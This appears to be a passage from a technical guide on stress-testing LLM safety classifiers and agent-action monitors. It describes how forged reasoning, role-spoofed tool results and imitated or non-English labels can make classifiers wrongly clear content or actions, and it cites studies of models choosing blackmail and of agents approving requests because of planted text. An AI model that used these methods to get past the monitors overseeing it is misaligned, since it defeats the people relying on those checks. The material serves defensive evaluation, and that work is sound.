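A classifier that passes the first two rows follows the rule when the moderators write it and ignores it when the seller does. Testers should run each false rule with and without a justification, since Liu and colleagues found a large difference between the two. For gpt-oss-safeguard, they can also compare the rules cited in the chain of thought with the policy. If the classifier applies a rule that appears only in the post, this comparison shows the cause of the wrong verdict more directly than a success rate could.

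## Testing whether forged reasoning changes the verdict

A chain of thought can explain a wrong verdict only if it helped to produce that verdict. Otherwise, the model may have decided first and then written a false rule into the chain to explain its decision. If the verdict does depend on the chain, the cheat seller could exploit this by adding text to his post that imitates the classifier's reasoning and concludes that the post is harmless.

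A tester therefore needs to check separately whether the classifier's own chain of reasoning causes its verdict and whether outside text can replace that chain, because the answers can differ. Developers rarely supply either answer. According to *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, existing reasoning-based classifiers generally come with no analysis of whether their explanations are faithful, meaning they reflect the actual basis of the decision.

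### Resampling the classifier's own chain

Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, tested GuardReasoner-VL-3B, the version of GuardReasoner for images. He sampled five chains for each item and compared the resulting verdicts in pairs. With r and r′ for two independent chains on the same item, the flip rate is

φ = P(y(r) ≠ y(r′))

The flip rate was 2.5% for text and 7.8% for images. Chain length was almost uncorrelated with whether the verdict was correct (−0.03).

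A low average can hide a few very unstable items. If a classifier always gave the same verdict on 95% of items and chose between two verdicts with equal probability on the rest, φ would be 2.5%, because two runs on those unstable items would disagree half the time. An attacker whose post falls among the unstable 5% could resubmit it until it passes, so a tester should report the flip rate for each item as well as the average.

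Na compared GuardReasoner-VL-3B with ResponseGuard, his own 2-billion-parameter classifier, which returns a probability without writing any reasoning. GuardReasoner-VL-3B wrote about 238 tokens per verdict and took a median of 10.12 seconds. ResponseGuard took 67.6 milliseconds on the same graphics card, about 150 times less. (Liu, Gao and colleagues reported 36 milliseconds per item for the text version of GuardReasoner, so timings depend heavily on the setup.)

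| Content under review | F1, ResponseGuard (no reasoning) | F1, GuardReasoner-VL-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Responses, text | 79.7% | 78.8% |
| Responses, with images | 71.6% | 71.2% |
| Prompts, text | 77.8% | 78.7% |
| Prompts, first image test | 65.5% | 70.9% |
| Prompts, second image test | 82.4% | 86.5% |

The reasoning classifier has a clear lead only on prompts with images. Na suspects the remaining difficulty with images comes from poor perception rather than the missing reasoning chain. When GuardReasoner-VL-3B gave its verdict, only about 6% of its attention went to the image, whereas an even spread would have put 47% there. But he also thinks both classifiers perceive images poorly, and a shared weakness can't by itself explain why one does better. The two differ in base model and training objective, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the chain. Na acknowledges this, and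 that he tested only one reasoning classifier on one family of benchmarks.

### What a stable verdict leaves open

Na concludes that the chain is largely a post-hoc justification of the verdict, but resampling can't establish this. Suppose a classifier's verdict always matches the conclusion of its chain because it copies it, and 99 out of 100 chains for a certain post conclude that it breaks the rules. The flip rate would be 2 × 0.99 × 0.01, or about 2%, even though the verdict depends entirely on the chain. A classifier that ignored its chain could have the same flip rate.

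The correlation with length is no better as evidence. Difficult items may cause both longer chains and more mistakes, which would hide any benefit from longer reasoning. Length also doesn't show whether the content of the chain matters.

In Na's earlier study of text classifiers, resampling changed 5.08% of verdicts. Na also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal values as input, on the values at the moment of the verdict. The probe's estimated probability of "harmful" was about 0.67 both at an early point in the chain and at the end. This suggests that the verdict was already available before the model had written most of its reasoning, which fits his finding that a model trained without chains scored just as well.

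However, the average could have stayed at 0.67 while individual items moved in both directions. A probe can also detect information that the model doesn't use to reach its verdict. Na tested familiar categories of harm, whereas AdaGuard's chains often changed the verdict on the policies it selected for reasoning.

### Why a stable classifier can still accept a forged chain

Resampling compares chains drawn from P(r | p, c), which the model would write anyway, while injection imposes a chain that the model would almost never write for that content. A classifier can therefore return the same verdict after every chain it writes itself and a different verdict after a forged one, and Na's low flip rate doesn't rule this out.

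Some forged chains may not change the verdict. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) distinguish on-policy changes to a chain, which the model could plausibly have written at that point, from off-policy changes, which it would not have. They studied scenarios in which reasoning models sometimes chose to blackmail someone, and inserted sentences into the chains that might discourage this, such as expressions of doubt. Sentences they wrote by hand or took from other chains had effects close to zero. When they instead resampled until the model itself produced a sentence with the intended meaning, the effects were much larger, and blackmail stopped entirely in some cases. The off-policy sentences tended to fit poorly with the surrounding text, and the models often ignored or soon overwrote them.

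Models can also recover from mistakes planted in their own reasoning. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) altered correct chains from nine open models at one of five points. The alterations included a faulty step, an invented fact and the opening of an unrelated chain. Each model then continued its own altered chain eight times. For most problems, at least five of the eight continuations still reached the right answer. Larger models recovered better, and early changes did more damage. Recovering from irrelevant or misleading insertions could more than triple the length of the chain.

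These conditions favoured recovery. The researchers used only problems that every model had already solved, and most alterations changed a single step, leaving the rest of a correct chain intact. The problems came from mathematics, science and logic, where a model can often catch an error by redoing a calculation. A classifier has fewer such checks when it decides whether a forum post is a genuine report or an advertisement.

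### Style as a cue to who wrote a passage

A forged chain might work better if the model mistakes it for its own reasoning. The markers at role boundaries are supposed to prevent this. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) argue in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that models also infer who wrote a passage from its style, and that they rely on style when it conflicts with the markers. They call this failure role confusion.

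The test covered six OpenAI chat models from 2025 and used 313 harmful requests. The requests succeeded at most 4% of the time when sent unaltered or with standard jailbreaks. When the user's message included forged reasoning, they succeeded more than 80% of the time on o4-mini and the two gpt-oss models, and 17% to 52% of the time on the three GPT-5 models.

Two variations suggest that the quality of the argument mattered little. Forged reasoning with an absurd justification, such as the colour of the user's shirt, succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 63% for a plausible one. When another model rewrote the forged reasoning in ordinary language but kept its argument, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. If the verdict had depended on the argument's merits, the absurd version should have succeeded much less often than the plausible one, and the rewritten version about as often as the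 original.

Ye and colleagues trained linear probes to recognise roles from the models' internal values. They placed identical passages of web text inside the markers for each role, so the probes could learn only the markers' effect on those values. They then ran the probes on an ordinary gpt-oss-20b conversation about gardening. The table shows the average probability the probe gave to "the model's own reasoning" for the passages that really were its reasoning.

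| Markers around the conversation | Probability of "own reasoning" |
|---|---|
| Correct markers | 85% |
| No markers | 83% |
| All text marked as the user's | 85% |

Removing or replacing the markers made almost no difference. The forged reasoning in the attacks scored 79% on average, compared with 68% for the models' genuine reasoning and 29% for the rewritten forgeries. The attack succeeded 9% of the time in the lowest-scoring group of attempts and 90% in the highest-scoring group. These groups mix original and rewritten forgeries, so part of this trend repeats the earlier drop from 61% to 10%. The rewriting may also have changed more than style, for example by making the argument less forceful.

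Some evidence counts against a general rule. For *RFEval*, a benchmark of whether stated reasoning drives a model's answers, Han, Lee and Do (2026) tried planting reasoning in closed models through ordinary conversation turns, but the models frequently treated it as text from the user. OpenAI's o3 had written the planted reasoning, so its style may not have matched that of the other models.

None of these experiments measured wrong verdicts from a safety classifier. The result for gpt-oss-20b is still a good reason to test its derivative gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, though the additional training could have made the classifier more or less vulnerable. Role confusion may also help explain why a written justification made the false criteria in Liu, Tang and Tung's study so much more effective.

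*Strong but Brittle* (2025) likewise finds that chat models which reason about safety can refuse nearly every harmful request in ordinary tests and still fail under simple attacks.

### AdvChain: continuing a chain that has gone wrong

In *AdvChain*, Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested whether a chat model can recover when its reasoning turns towards a harmful answer. They collected 150 cases in which DeepSeek-R1-7B had reasoned safely and refused a harmful request. A second model rewrote each chain of reasoning, inserting a thought partway through that moved it towards compliance. The model under test then continued from there, and the attack counted as a success if the final answer was harmful.

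The researchers also built a training set of 1,000 chains that contain errors and then correct them. Of these, 800 start to justify a harmful request, then identify the mistake and return to a refusal. The other 200 start to treat a harmless request as dangerous, then correct the mistake and help. The researchers compared models trained on this set with models trained on other collections of safe reasoning. Three of these collections also had 1,000 examples, while RealSafe-R1 had 15,000.

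| Training | Attack success, DeepSeek-R1-7B | Attack success, Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| No additional safety training | 74.7% | 30.0% |
| UnsafeChain | 60.7% | 39.3% |
| STAR-1 | 54.7% | 12.7% |
| SafeChain | 44.0% | 14.0% |
| RealSafe-R1 | 14.7% | Not tested |
| AdvChain | 9.3% | 8.7% |

Training on recovery clearly helped DeepSeek-R1-7B. Some smaller differences could be due to chance, because each figure comes from only 150 cases. The 95% interval for AdvChain on DeepSeek-R1-7B (about 6% to 15%) overlaps with the interval for RealSafe-R1 (about 10% to 21%). On Qwen3-4B, AdvChain's 4-point lead over STAR-1 is also too small to be reliable.

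AdvChain's advantage over RealSafe-R1 is easier to see on harmless requests. On a test of safe questions that sound dangerous, the original DeepSeek-R1-7B refused 16.8%, the AdvChain version 18.0%, STAR-1 42.0% and RealSafe-R1 66.4%. The 200 examples of unnecessary caution probably helped keep AdvChain's refusal rate low, since when the researchers varied the mix, a larger share of these examples led to fewer refusals of harmless requests.

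Zhu and colleagues attribute the original weakness to a snowball effect, in which a small error grows as the chain continues. They had GPT-4o rate the harmfulness of steps in two models' chains on a five-point scale, and average ratings rose from below 1.5 to above 4. But they had selected chains that began safely and ended in a harmful answer, so some increase was inevitable. The ratings don't show how often small errors grow in unselected chains.

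The test may also make AdvChain look more robust than it is, because the inserted thoughts resemble the errors in its training data. Models wrote both, and both move a safe chain towards compliance. The researchers acknowledge that their examples may not cover every kind of safety violation and that they didn't train on manipulation spread over several turns.

AdvChain concerns chat models that reason about safety, not separate classifiers. Its test also gives the attacker more access than the cheat seller has, because the altered chain goes where the model's own reasoning belongs, while the seller can write only in his post. AdvChain therefore shows that training can help a model recover from a bad chain, but it doesn't show that a classifier would recognise that forged reasoning in the content isn't its own.

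### Four conditions for a deployed classifier

A developer can separate these possibilities by running the same posts under four conditions. The forum would choose some cheat offers that the classifier flags and some harmless posts that it clears, because forged reasoning can change the verdict in either direction.

| Condition | What the tester does |
|---|---|
| Own chain | Runs the classifier normally |
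| No chain | Ends the reasoning section at once, so that the model goes straight to its verdict |
| Resampled chain | Runs the unaltered input several more times with random sampling on |
| Contradictory chain | Starts the reasoning section with an argument for the opposite verdict and lets the model continue |

The no-chain condition can exaggerate the importance of reasoning. A model that has always reasoned before answering may do badly without a chain simply because the format is unfamiliar. If the classifier has a mode without reasoning, the tester should use that instead.

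Han and colleagues require the contradictory chain to oppose the classifier's own conclusion, because planted reasoning that agrees with that conclusion reveals little. If the answer stays the same, the planted text may have reinforced it or had no effect. If the answer changes, something else may be responsible.

The chain should also resemble the classifier's own reasoning, since Macar and colleagues found that models often disregard text that doesn't fit. A tester can get such a chain by running the classifier on the same post with the violated rule removed from the policy. If the classifier clears the post, the tester can move that chain into a run with the full policy, after removing references to rule numbers that no longer match.

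The next table gives the conclusion that each pattern supports. "Same" means the same as the verdict with the classifier's own chain.

| No chain | Resampled chain | Contradictory chain | Conclusion supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | Same | The verdict probably doesn't depend much on the chain, although the model may have noticed and rejected the planted argument |
| Same | Same | Changes | The classifier doesn't need a chain to reach this verdict, but a bad chain can override it |
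| Changes | Same | Changes | The verdict depends on the chain and is stable because the model's own chains agree |
| Changes | Same | Same | Reasoning helps, and the classifier recovers from a bad start |
| Either | Often changes | Either | The verdict is unstable, so a change in another condition may be due to chance |

The text the model writes after the contradictory chain helps distinguish the two explanations in the first row. If the model identifies the error and returns to the policy, the classifier has recovered. If the model accepts the planted argument but still returns the original verdict, the verdict doesn't follow from the written reasoning. *ConsisGuard* (2026) argues that a classifier's reasoning should apply the policy and that its verdict should follow from that reasoning. A tester can check these two requirements separately.

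A general faithfulness score is not an adequate measure of security. Han and colleagues tested 12 open models on 7,186 problems and classed 49.7% of outputs as unfaithful, mostly because the reasoning and the answer took inconsistent positions. They also count a model as unfaithful if planted reasoning doesn't change the position of either its later reasoning or its answer. A classifier that rejected forged reasoning and kept the right verdict would therefore count as unfaithful, even though this is the behavior the forum needs.

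### Moving the contradictory argument into the post

Placing a forged chain of reasoning in the classifier's reasoning section tests whether the verdict can depend on it. The seller controls only the post, so the tester also needs a version with the contradictory argument there, written in the style of the classifier's reasoning. This version needs two controls, one with the same argument in ordinary prose and one with harmless filler of the same length.

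Suppose the forum starts with 100 cheat offers that the classifier flags and gets these results.

| Version | Offers cleared |
|---|---|
| No chain | 3 |
| Resampled chain | 2 |
| Contradictory chain in the reasoning section | 70 |
| Same argument in the post, styled as reasoning | 35 |
| Same argument in the post, in ordinary prose | 6 |
| Filler in the post | 2 |

The classifier rarely needs its chain of thought to reach its verdict, so resampling alone would make it look stable, but a forged chain usually overrides the verdict. The bypass rate is 70% when the forgery is in the reasoning section, but the seller can't write there, so his rate is 35%. Most of that 35% depends on the style of his text, which suggests role confusion, where the classifier mistakes his text for its own reasoning. If the same argument in ordinary prose had also cleared about 35 offers, the cause would more likely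 have been the argument itself or a false rule within it.

One more run can show whether the attack works through the classifier's reasoning chain. The tester removes the forged text from the post and has the classifier give a new verdict using the chain it wrote when that text was present. If the new verdict is still wrong, the chain is enough to cause the error. If it is correct, the forged text probably affected the earlier verdict directly.

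Macar and colleagues used this method on 40 multiple-choice questions where a hint had made a model more likely to choose a wrong answer. They took chains that never mentioned the hint and moved progressively longer parts of them to the same questions without the hint. The model generally chose the wrong answer more often as the parts got longer. Forged text might influence a classifier's chain in the same way, so a chain that never mentions the forgery doesn't rule out that the forgery changed the verdict.

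These tests require editing the reasoning section, which developers can do with open models such as gpt-oss-safeguard. Han and colleagues found that closed services often prevent users from editing it. A developer who relies on such a service can still resample the verdict and run the three versions that change only the post. Those runs measure what the seller could achieve, but not how much the verdict depends on the classifier's own reasoning.

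## Testing classifiers that approve or block an agent's actions

The cheat seller can influence the forum's classifier only through his post. An attacker has more ways to influence a classifier that checks the actions of an agent, a language model that uses tools such as email, files and payment systems. The agent proposes an action, the classifier allows or blocks it, and software enforces the decision.

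The classifier's input may include the user's request u, the tool results t, the agent's stated reasoning r and the proposed action a. Under policy p, the verdict y then has the probability

P(y | p, u, t, r, a)

An attacker who plants text in a file or web page writes part of t. The agent reads t before writing r and a, so the planted text can influence both.

Whether an agent's payment is acceptable depends on who approved it, whereas a cheat offer breaks the forum's rules because of what it says. A miss is therefore an unauthorized action that the classifier allows, and a false positive is an authorized action that it blocks.

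### An invoice that claims finance has approved it

Suppose an employee asks an agent to file a supplier's invoice in the accounts folder. The invoice contains a note saying that the finance department has already approved the payment. The agent files the invoice, then proposes to pay it, saying that finance has approved. The classifier should allow the filing and block the payment.

| Evidence | Who controls it | What it can establish |
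|---|---|---|
| "File this invoice" | The employee | Permission to file, but not to pay |
| The company's payment rules | The developer | Who may approve a payment, and up to what amount |
| The note on the invoice | The supplier, or anyone who altered the file | What the invoice claims |
| The agent's explanation | The agent, which has read the note | Why the agent wants to pay |
| A record that software fetches from the approval system | The named approver | Permission to pay, if it covers this supplier and amount and is still valid |

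The agent's explanation only repeats the invoice, so it is not independent evidence that the invoice is correct. An approval that the agent itself enters is not independent evidence either. In *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026), text on a web page led a browser agent to approve an access request in all 53 runs of a task that only required reading. The runs were on the researchers' own test server.

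A tester also needs the opposite case, with the same invoice and payment but a valid record in the approval system, to catch a classifier that blocks every payment.

### The same action with and without permission

*Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built on this principle. Each of its 50 scenarios has four versions with the same action, such as a refund, but different evidence about whether it is permitted. The action is permitted in two versions and forbidden in the other two, for instance because someone has withdrawn permission. Three security experts labelled every version. Approved actions ran in a local test environment, so they put no real money or data at risk.

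On the 160 test items, Qwen3Guard allowed 72 of the 80 forbidden actions. It checks for fixed categories of harmful content, and none of them covers a refund. gpt-oss-safeguard was given a policy on authorization and classified all 160 items correctly.

It did worse on 1,215 permission questions from public examples of access-control software, answering 84.2% correctly. It wrongly denied 174 of the 767 permitted requests, including one from a user who wanted to see an expense she had submitted. The general-purpose model Qwen3.5-27B answered 99.1% correctly and wrongly approved one request. Requiring both models to agree removed that error but rejected another 171 permitted requests.

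A blocked action doesn't prove that the classifier judged it correctly, or at all. When Jing and colleagues asked a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, for a structured review, 117 to 124 of the 160 answers were unusable, and the software blocked the corresponding actions by default. Forcing the output into a fixed format made every answer usable. Testers should therefore count unusable answers separately from denials.

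### When a tool result passes for a user message

The note on the invoice makes a false claim but doesn't hide its source. A more deceptive document could imitate a new message from the employee. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) calls this role spoofing. It exploits role confusion to give the attacker's text the authority of a user's request.

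Ordinary text can't produce the special tokens that mark role boundaries, so a model could find a message's true role by looking for the last genuine marker. Edelman and colleagues prove that even a two-layer model can do this. But two shortcuts work just as well on ordinary training data. A model can infer the role from style and content, as in the tests by Ye and colleagues, or it can treat any text that resembles a marker as genuine. An attacker who imitates both a user's style and the markers exploits both shortcuts.

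To measure the effect, the researchers used AgentDojo, a test environment with simulated email, calendars and files. They compared how often a model carried out a task when the user requested it and when a forged message in a tool result requested it. The user's requests serve as a baseline because a model that refuses a forged request might have refused the user too. GPT-5.4 complied with the user 49.8% of the time and with the forged message 47.8% of the time, a ratio of 96%. Across six models, the ratio ranged from 63% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 104% for Claude Opus 5, the latter within the margin of error of 100%.

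In a simpler set of simulated tasks, the forgery succeeded 72.5% of the time against Gemini 3.1 Pro and at least 98.5% against five other models.

The main AgentDojo test let the attacker insert any ordinary characters into the tool result. With AgentDojo's default formatting, which rewrites some characters, the attack failed on Opus 5 but reached a ratio of 87% on GPT-5.4. With another format that also restricted the attacker, the attack reached 84% on Opus 5, so formatting tool results is not a dependable defence.

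### Training and probes against role spoofing

Edelman and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-27B to resist one kind of forgery at a time. The table shows how often each version correctly identified who had sent a message. None of the test forgeries appeared in training.

| Test | Original model | Trained on misleading content | Trained on imitated markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading content | 0% | 100% | 0% |
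| Imitation of Qwen's own markers | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Imitation of other markers | 0% | 36.2% | 100% |

Each version became more resistant to the kind of forgery it was trained on but gained little resistance to the other. A developer who trains a model against ordinary planted instructions may therefore leave it vulnerable to imitated markers.

The other mitigation leaves the model unchanged. The software already has each message's true role, so it can detect a forgery by checking which role the model has assigned. Asking the model directly exposed every forgery until the planted text also included instructions on how to answer. Detection then fell to 25% on Qwen3.5-27B and 0% on Gemma 4 31B.

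Linear probes on the models' internal values worked much better. For each token in a tool result, the probe estimates whether the model treats it as tool output, and the software flags the result if any token appears to belong to another role. The researchers trained the probes on conversations made of random tokens so that they had to rely on structure. On both models, the probes detected over 99% of forgeries, including ones that direct questions had failed to catch, without flagging any clean tool results.

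That figure comes from a curve of results at different thresholds on the test data, so a threshold chosen in advance might do slightly worse. The test also counted only forgeries that had fooled the model at least once in eight attempts. No attacker tried to evade the probe itself, and the search that Jia and colleagues used against *Attention Tracker* is a reason to test the probe against such attacks.

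The probe wouldn't catch the original invoice, because the model could correctly attribute the note to the document and still believe it. All these experiments tested agents or general models, not approval classifiers. An approval classifier that receives tool results could make the same mistake, but its error rate is unknown.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI show their classifiers

One way to protect the classifier from forged messages in tool results is to remove those results from its input. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, does this in its auto mode, which uses a classifier to decide on most actions that would otherwise need human approval. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a similar feature that keeps some tool results in the classifier's input. The table is based on the descriptions in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* and OpenAI's *Auto-review*.

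| Text | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| User's messages | Shown | Shown |
| Agent's tool calls | Shown | Relevant ones shown |
| Tool results | Hidden | Relevant ones shown |
| Agent's messages to the user | Hidden | Shown |
| Agent's private reasoning | Hidden | Hidden |

Anthropic's software removes text according to its true role, so a forged user message in a tool result is removed with the rest of the result. An attacker can still fool the agent into proposing a harmful action, but can't give the classifier a false reason to allow it. In the invoice example, the classifier would see the user's request to file the invoice and the agent's proposal to pay it, without any claim that the payment was approved.

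If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent proposes to cancel a particular one, a classifier that isn't given tool results can't determine whether the agent found the job number in a search or made it up. But when Anthropic added the agent's messages and tool results to the input, the classifier got worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request. Given only the tool calls, it caught the most of these actions but also blocked ones that users had plainly asked for.

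The classifier first gives a quick verdict without reasoning, then reasons about any action it has flagged. This second stage can clear flagged actions but can't catch any that the first stage missed. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, reasoning cut the false-positive rate from 8.5% to 0.4%. On 52 real actions that had exceeded the user's instructions, it raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% (95% interval about 9% to 30%).

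In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to the action. For example, asking an agent to clean up a pull request (a proposed code change) doesn't authorize it to overwrite the branch's history. Similarly, when an employee asks an agent to "deal with" an invoice, it's unclear whether the agent may pay it.

The design also gives user messages a lot of weight. When *Ajar* (2026) put the instruction for a tool call in the user's input, auto mode allowed every call tested. This creates a problem when one agent delegates work to another, because the first agent's instructions appear to the second as user messages. Anthropic therefore checks the task when the first agent delegates it, while the user's original request is still available for comparison.

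A classifier can also get more context without relying on the agent's account. After Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested auto mode with synthetic attacks, Anthropic gave the classifier facts such as whether a code repository is public. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. That average includes attacks Apollo had shared with Anthropic, but the classifier also caught about half of the withheld attacks it had previously missed. In the invoice example, the added context would be a record from the approval system.

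### How well the two designs work

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the classifier for Codex approved 99.1% of a sample of requests from real use at OpenAI. It denied 90.3% of synthetic actions that exceeded the user's instructions and 99.3% of those caused by planted instructions in three attack categories. The 99.3% rate fell to 90.2% when other categories, such as destructive deletion, were included, though the researchers considered many of the actions it missed not serious enough to block. Red-teamers still found ways to mislead the classifier into approving commands without the user's permission.

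These figures can't be compared directly with Anthropic's, because the actions were different. Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test both products on 72 scenarios with planted instructions, each run ten times.

| Agent | Attack success without approval classifier | Attack success with approval classifier |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% |
| Recent Claude models in Claude Code | 0.09% | 0% |

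The comparison provides little evidence about whether hiding tool results works better. The Claude models resisted nearly every attack without the classifier, so it had almost nothing to stop. OpenAI's classifier appears to have prevented more than two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, and OpenAI has since updated it.

Human reviewers aren't necessarily a safer alternative. In another Anthropic study, 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among their approval requests. They blocked it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. However, the testers might have been more careful if they had been working on their own projects.

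### Does the agent's reasoning help or mislead?

Anthropic hides the agent's messages from the classifier so that the agent can't talk it into a bad decision. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) gives this concern some support. Small classifiers caught violations when they received only a model's answer, but missed some of them when they also received its self-justifying reasoning. The reasoning misled a stronger classifier on at most 2 of 60 items. The classifiers judged whether chat answers followed written principles, not whether an agent should act.

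*ToolRosetta* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) tested the same choice on recorded agent steps, without executing them. Removing the agent's rationale changed most classifiers' verdicts, but not in a consistent direction. On AgentDojo steps, it lowered Claude Sonnet 5's false-positive rate by 3.2 points without reducing the share of unsafe steps the model caught. The rationale had repeated the attacker's instructions and made some harmless steps look suspicious. Without the rationale, the false-positive rate of AgentDoG, a classifier built for agent records, rose by 11.9 points.

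An agent's reasoning can also reveal what it intends. On a set of malicious requests, when Gemini 3.8 Flash couldn't see the user's request, removing the agent's rationale lowered the share of unsafe steps it caught by 4.4 points. Removing the rationale made no difference when it could see the request. A classifier may therefore need the agent's reasoning less if it has the user's request.

Detecting harm in a model's reasoning is a separate skill from detecting it in the final answer. *Reasoning Shield* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared how six existing moderation tools judged models' final answers and their reasoning traces. Every tool did worse on the traces, with F1 scores 0.2 to 35.2 points lower. Traces are longer than answers, and a trace that ends in a refusal can still contain harmful details midway through.

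The researchers then trained models of 1 and 3 billion parameters on 7,000 labelled traces. The larger one reached an F1 of 91.8% on their test set, which included traces from models and question sources absent from training. But the traces came from chat questions and were labelled by whether the text would help someone do harm. An agent's false statement that finance has approved an invoice would probably be labelled safe, because it contains no harmful instructions.

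A developer could therefore use the agent's reasoning only as grounds for suspicion. One classifier would decide whether the evidence authorizes the action, without seeing the reasoning. A second would read the reasoning and could block the action or alert a person. To check whether separating them is worthwhile, a tester can run the unauthorized payment through a single classifier three times, first with no reasoning, then with a neutral explanation, and then with the false claim of approval. If the classifier approves the payment only when given the false claim, it is treating the agent's word as authorization.

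### From chat to agent records

A classifier that scores well on chat messages may still judge an agent's work poorly. In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) tested classifiers on ATBench, which contains records of long agent tasks, and PolicyGuardBench, which tests whether an agent's steps comply with a policy.

| Classifier | Designed for | F1, ATBench | F1, PolicyGuardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
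| Llama Guard 3 8B | Chat | 7.3% | 59.5% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | Chat | 9.8% | 4.3% |
| PolicyGuard-4B | Policy violations | 7.1% | 87.6% |
| AgentDoG-4B | Agent records | 71.1% | 60.6% |
| UniGuard-0.6B | Chat and agent records | 66.4% | 64.8% |

Pham and colleagues made UniGuard by retraining Qwen3Guard 0.6B. They took 1,000 cases from public chat datasets and had a model rewrite them as conversations and as records of one or several agents. Besides the usual training on labels, they rewarded the classifier for representing different versions of a case similarly. Without this reward, F1 on ATBench fell to 42.6%. UniGuard's average F1 on ordinary chat tests dropped by only 0.35 points.

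Skill at chat moderation therefore carried over to judging agents' actions only after training on agent records, even synthetic ones. The F1 of 66.4% isn't reassuring by itself either, because a classifier that flagged every record would score slightly higher on a test with equal numbers of safe and unsafe records.

The improvement in UniGuard's confidence scores is more informative. Pham and colleagues sort verdicts into bins by confidence and calculate the expected calibration error,

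ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|, summed over all bins b

where n_b is the number of verdicts in a bin and N is the total. On ATBench, the error fell from 49.2 points for Qwen3Guard to 7.9 for UniGuard. This matters to a developer who sends uncertain cases to a person, because a classifier that is confidently wrong would never refer them. The test used recorded tasks, and Pham and colleagues don't claim that the results extend to new tools or policies.

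Even a classifier built for agents may judge the same action differently depending on how the agent writes it. Demirkiran and Ernstberger rewrote structured tool calls as equivalent shell commands, which coding agents often use. On AgentDojo steps, this raised the false-positive rates of four of the five specialised classifiers by 21 to 47 points. The rates for the fifth and for most of the general-purpose models barely changed. Converting the commands back to the original format before classification removed the effect, but this works only when software can recover the original call exactly. A developer whose agent writes arbitrary code would have to test the classifier on that code.

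## Hardening the classifier through its input format and training

A developer whose classifier fails these tests can reword the policy, clean or screen the content, mark the content's boundaries more securely, or retrain the model. Kanwat tried all of these on Shieldstral against imitated tasks, and his study provides most of the direct evidence on these defences in safety classifiers. Other research mostly concerns general instruction-following models, so its results only partly apply to classifiers.

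### Warnings, escaping and fences

The simplest measure is to add a sentence to the policy warning the classifier about manipulation. This did not change Kanwat's bypass rate, as one would expect with an attack that gives the classifier no instructions.

Warnings are unreliable even against plainly worded injected instructions. Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024), in *StruQ*, planted instructions in data that a 7-billion-parameter Llama model was processing. One attack succeeded 96% of the time without a defence, 83% with a warning before the data, and 39% when the prompt repeated the original task after the data. Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, found that repeating the task did not help Llama 3 8B, where the highest attack success rate went from 51% to 55%. Adding one worked example of the right response to an injection cut the highest rate from 51% to 0.5% on that model,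 but only from 75% to 45% on the older Llama model. A developer therefore has to test any new wording on the classifier that will use it.

Putting instructions after the content isn't a reliable fix for classifiers either. Qwen3Guard's standard prompt already does this, and Kanwat's attack on it imitated the closing instructions too.

The next measures change the content before the classifier reads it, by escaping characters that could form a label, stripping out labels, or fencing the content with a marker. On Shieldstral, where the imitated task had cleared every flagged request, the bypass rate was still 88% after Kanwat escaped brackets, 91% after he stripped labels, and 93% when he fenced the content with a one-time marker. Escaping and stripping probably help so little partly because Shieldstral accepts many styles of label, so an attacker can switch to one that the software doesn't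 alter. Fencing is weak because the model has never learned what the marker means.

### Detecting imitated labels

Software can also reject content that looks like an attack. Kanwat built a detector from a fixed list of English label styles and control markers. It flags any content that contains one of these and sends everything else to Shieldstral.

The detector stopped every attack whose labels were on the list. New types of attack bypassed it 23.2% of the time, and all of those bypasses came from two types with labels in other languages. Spanish labels in an unlisted style got past it 97.2% of the time, and Chinese labels 88.4%. A longer list would catch both, but an attacker could then switch to a language the list doesn't cover.

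The larger problem is that the detector flags many harmless posts. Kanwat wrote harmless texts that contain labels for ordinary reasons, such as lists of questions and answers, forms and chat logs. Shieldstral flagged 5.8% of them on its own and 58.6% with the detector. On the forum, the detector could flag many trade listings and pasted conversations.

A less strict version uses the labels only to split the content into parts. Shieldstral scores each part and the whole, and the software keeps the highest score. This version flagged 9.8% of the harmless structured texts, because a label alone no longer got a post flagged. But it relies on the same list, so it missed the same languages, and its bypass rate was 23.4%. It also needs an extra run of the classifier for each part.

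### Reserved boundary tokens, StruQ and SecAlign

A developer can have the software mark the start and end of the content with reserved tokens that no user's text can produce, instead of plain-text labels. If a user types the name of a reserved token, the software deletes it or converts it into ordinary tokens.

Kanwat switched off the setting that turns typed markers into control tokens, then checked which control tokens the content could still produce. It could produce none on Shieldstral and Llama Guard 3. It could still produce 12 of the 26 added tokens on Qwen3Guard and 242 of 249 on ShieldGemma, because the developers of those two models had not registered these tokens as special. If a developer used one of them as a boundary, an attacker could forge it.

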